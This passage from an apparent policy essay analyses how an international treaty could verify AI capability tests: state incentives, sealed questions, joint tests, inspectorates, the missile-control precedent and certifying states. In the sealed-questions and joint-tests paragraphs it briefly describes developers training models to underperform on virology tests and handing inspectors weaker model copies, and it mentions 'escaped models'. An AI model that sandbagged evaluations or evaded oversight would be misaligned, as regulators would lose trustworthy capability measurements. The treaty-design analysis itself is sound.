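Each state gains 2 points by testing loosely, whatever the other does. But if both test loosely, both end up worse off than if neither had. This result depends on how much the states fear the models. If each state lost 5 points instead of 3 for every escaped model, neither would gain by testing loosely, even if it expected the other to cheat. Evidence that convinces both governments of the danger may therefore help a treaty more than better inspections would.

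If the fear is not that great, the states could change how they test.

| Arrangement | State X's scores | Licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Each state tests its own, State X loosely | 58, 48, 43, 33, 18 | 1 |
| Mutual recognition of results | 58, 48, 43, 33, 18 | 1 |
| Sealed questions | 62, 52, 47, 37, 22 | 2 |
| Joint tests with State Y's tools | 66, 56, 51, 41, 26 | 3 |
| International inspectorate with sealed questions and good tools | 70, 60, 55, 45, 30 | 3 |

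*Mutual recognition* means that each state accepts the other's test results. Scholefield and colleagues expect a treaty to need it, because an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. Mutual recognition saves companies from repeating tests, but it doesn't make the tests better. It could even make matters worse, because results from State X's lax tests would also let its developers sell in State Y without a license.

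Before relying on mutual recognition, the states could check the competence of each country's testing institute. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends its partner laboratories samples to identify, and a laboratory that does badly can lose its status. A neutral body could similarly train a model to have a harmless skill that appears only with good tools, send it to every institute and see which ones found the skill. This would expose an incompetent institute, but not one that tried less hard when testing its own country's companies.

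With *sealed questions*, each state writes half the test and publishes a digital fingerprint of its half, so it can't change the questions later. A computer that both states have inspected runs the test in a guarded room and reports only whether the model scored 50. Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, but they could still train it to do badly at virology in general. The problem of poor tools would also remain.

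In *joint tests*, State Y's experts bring their own tools and watch the work. They have to make sure that State X has not given them a weaker copy of the model. If the model is on sale, they can compare its answers with those that customers get. If it is unreleased, they need to know how the developer used its chips. If the records show a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the experts have seen only small models, they have not seen the model that run produced. Compute monitoring would therefore be useful even in a treaty with a pure capability trigger, because inspectors could use it to learn which models to ask for.

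An *international inspectorate* could combine these methods if states admitted it. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. But no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to rely heavily on their own intelligence services instead, but spies can find chips more easily than they can find out what an AI system is able to do.

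### The missile precedent

States have agreed before on a control that depends on what a machine can do. In 1987 Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 members. Its members agreed to refuse nearly all exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms, so the governments used the two limits as a proxy for the harm they feared.

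The regime's rules on measurement are a good model for AI. They define a missile's range as the farthest its design allows with full tanks, whatever limits the seller has put on its use. Officials must also consider that the same missile will fly farther with a lighter load. The seller therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a software limit or a heavy dummy warhead. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model with its safeguards off and the best tools attached.

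But a missile's range follows from physics. Without air resistance or the Earth's curvature, the maximum range would be v² / g, where v is the missile's speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 300 kilometers requires a speed of about 1.7 kilometers per second. Engineers can estimate that speed from the missile's size, fuel and engine, and a rival can track a test flight by radar. No formula gives a model's skill at virology from its size, and nobody can watch from abroad as a laboratory tests it. A model can also become more capable after its release if users find better ways to prompt it.

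Even missile ranges have caused bitter disputes. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond the 500-kilometer limit in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometers. The United States left the treaty in 2019. In 2020, after the other members of the missile regime had failed to agree on the change, it loosened its export rules for large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour. Exact numbers leave states less to argue about, but a government can still reinterpret a rule when it wants to export something the rule restricts.

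The regime is also much less ambitious than a licensing treaty. It has no inspectors, lets each government decide on its own exports, and does not limit which missiles members build. China has never joined. A similar agreement on AI might restrict the transfer of a dangerous model's weights without setting rules on who needs a license to develop one. It would not stop the spread of weights that a developer had already published, since anyone can copy them.

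### Licensing firms or certifying states

A treaty could create an international body that licenses developers directly. OpenAI suggested something close to this in its 2023 post on superintelligence. Every developer would face the same test, and a country without its own experts would not need to find any. But the body's staff would have to see the most valuable models in the world, and governments would have to let foreign officials stop work at their leading companies.

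*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states rather than companies. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's rules met a minimum standard and whether its regulators enforced them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a state with leading laboratories would not have to expose their secrets. A state that lacked the staff to monitor its firms could ask the organization to do so directly.

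Three existing bodies, one each for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering, serve as models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explains that these bodies monitor whether governments adopt good rules and, in some cases, whether governments enforce them. Such monitoring is more intrusive than publishing standards but less intrusive than sending inspectors to data centers.

| | Licensing firms | Certifying states |
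|---|---|---|
| Who applies the capability test | The international body | Each state's regulator |
| Who sees the models | International staff | Mostly national staff |
| What happens after a violation | The firm loses its license | The state loses trade |
| How it could fail | States refuse access | A state has good rules but tests loosely |

States would enforce certification through trade. Certified states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states AI chips. Enforcing these bans could be a condition of certification, so a state that stopped would risk losing its certification. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think a few major countries could start such a scheme and draw in others.

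The threat would probably work on small and medium-sized countries. It is less believable against the United States or China, because so many products now involve AI from one or the other that customs officers could hardly sort them. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, so a government could exempt its most dangerous model by moving it to the defense ministry.

Certification alone would not solve the problem of State X, whose laws are exactly as agreed. A certifier who read the laws and visited the institute would find a proper test and pass mark. To notice the institute's poor tools, the certifier would have to examine the records of individual tests or send the institute a model with a hidden skill. Certification may therefore suit a compute trigger better, because a certifier can compare declared training runs with chip and power records. Trager and colleagues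 define frontier AI by its capabilities, as models able to threaten public safety, but the threshold they suggest for regulation is 10^24 FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

### What governments have agreed so far

Friendly governments already test models together. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work with nine countries and the European Commission as members, but not China. For its first joint exercise, the network chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, so no company had to give foreign testers access to a secret model. The exercise covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, and the testers found that small differences in method could change the results. A 2025 exercise included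 hacking tasks.

These exercises are good practice for a treaty. They don't show that rivals could do the same, because the members mostly trust one another and no company's legal position depended on a score. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that evaluations can't yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. A treaty that exempted developers with low scores would use evaluations in nearly that way.

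Agreements among a wider group of governments are much vaguer. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no common risk limits, so nothing in it could serve as a trigger.

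Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). An earlier appeal, *Red Lines*, had urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026. Governments have not agreed on such limits, and less than a month remains before that deadline.

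Governments' priorities help explain the slow progress. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a consultation that drew more than 1,500 submissions before an international meeting in 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and equipment) first, while most other groups put safety first. The American official who spoke at the meeting stressed adoption and economic growth.

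Guterres's year would be long enough for willing states, perhaps including China, to build a shared hacking range and test the same open-weight models on it. They would learn whether their testers get similar scores before any license depended on those scores. They could do much the same in biology, though more slowly, by using harmless stand-in tasks. They would probably have to leave out nuclear weapons.
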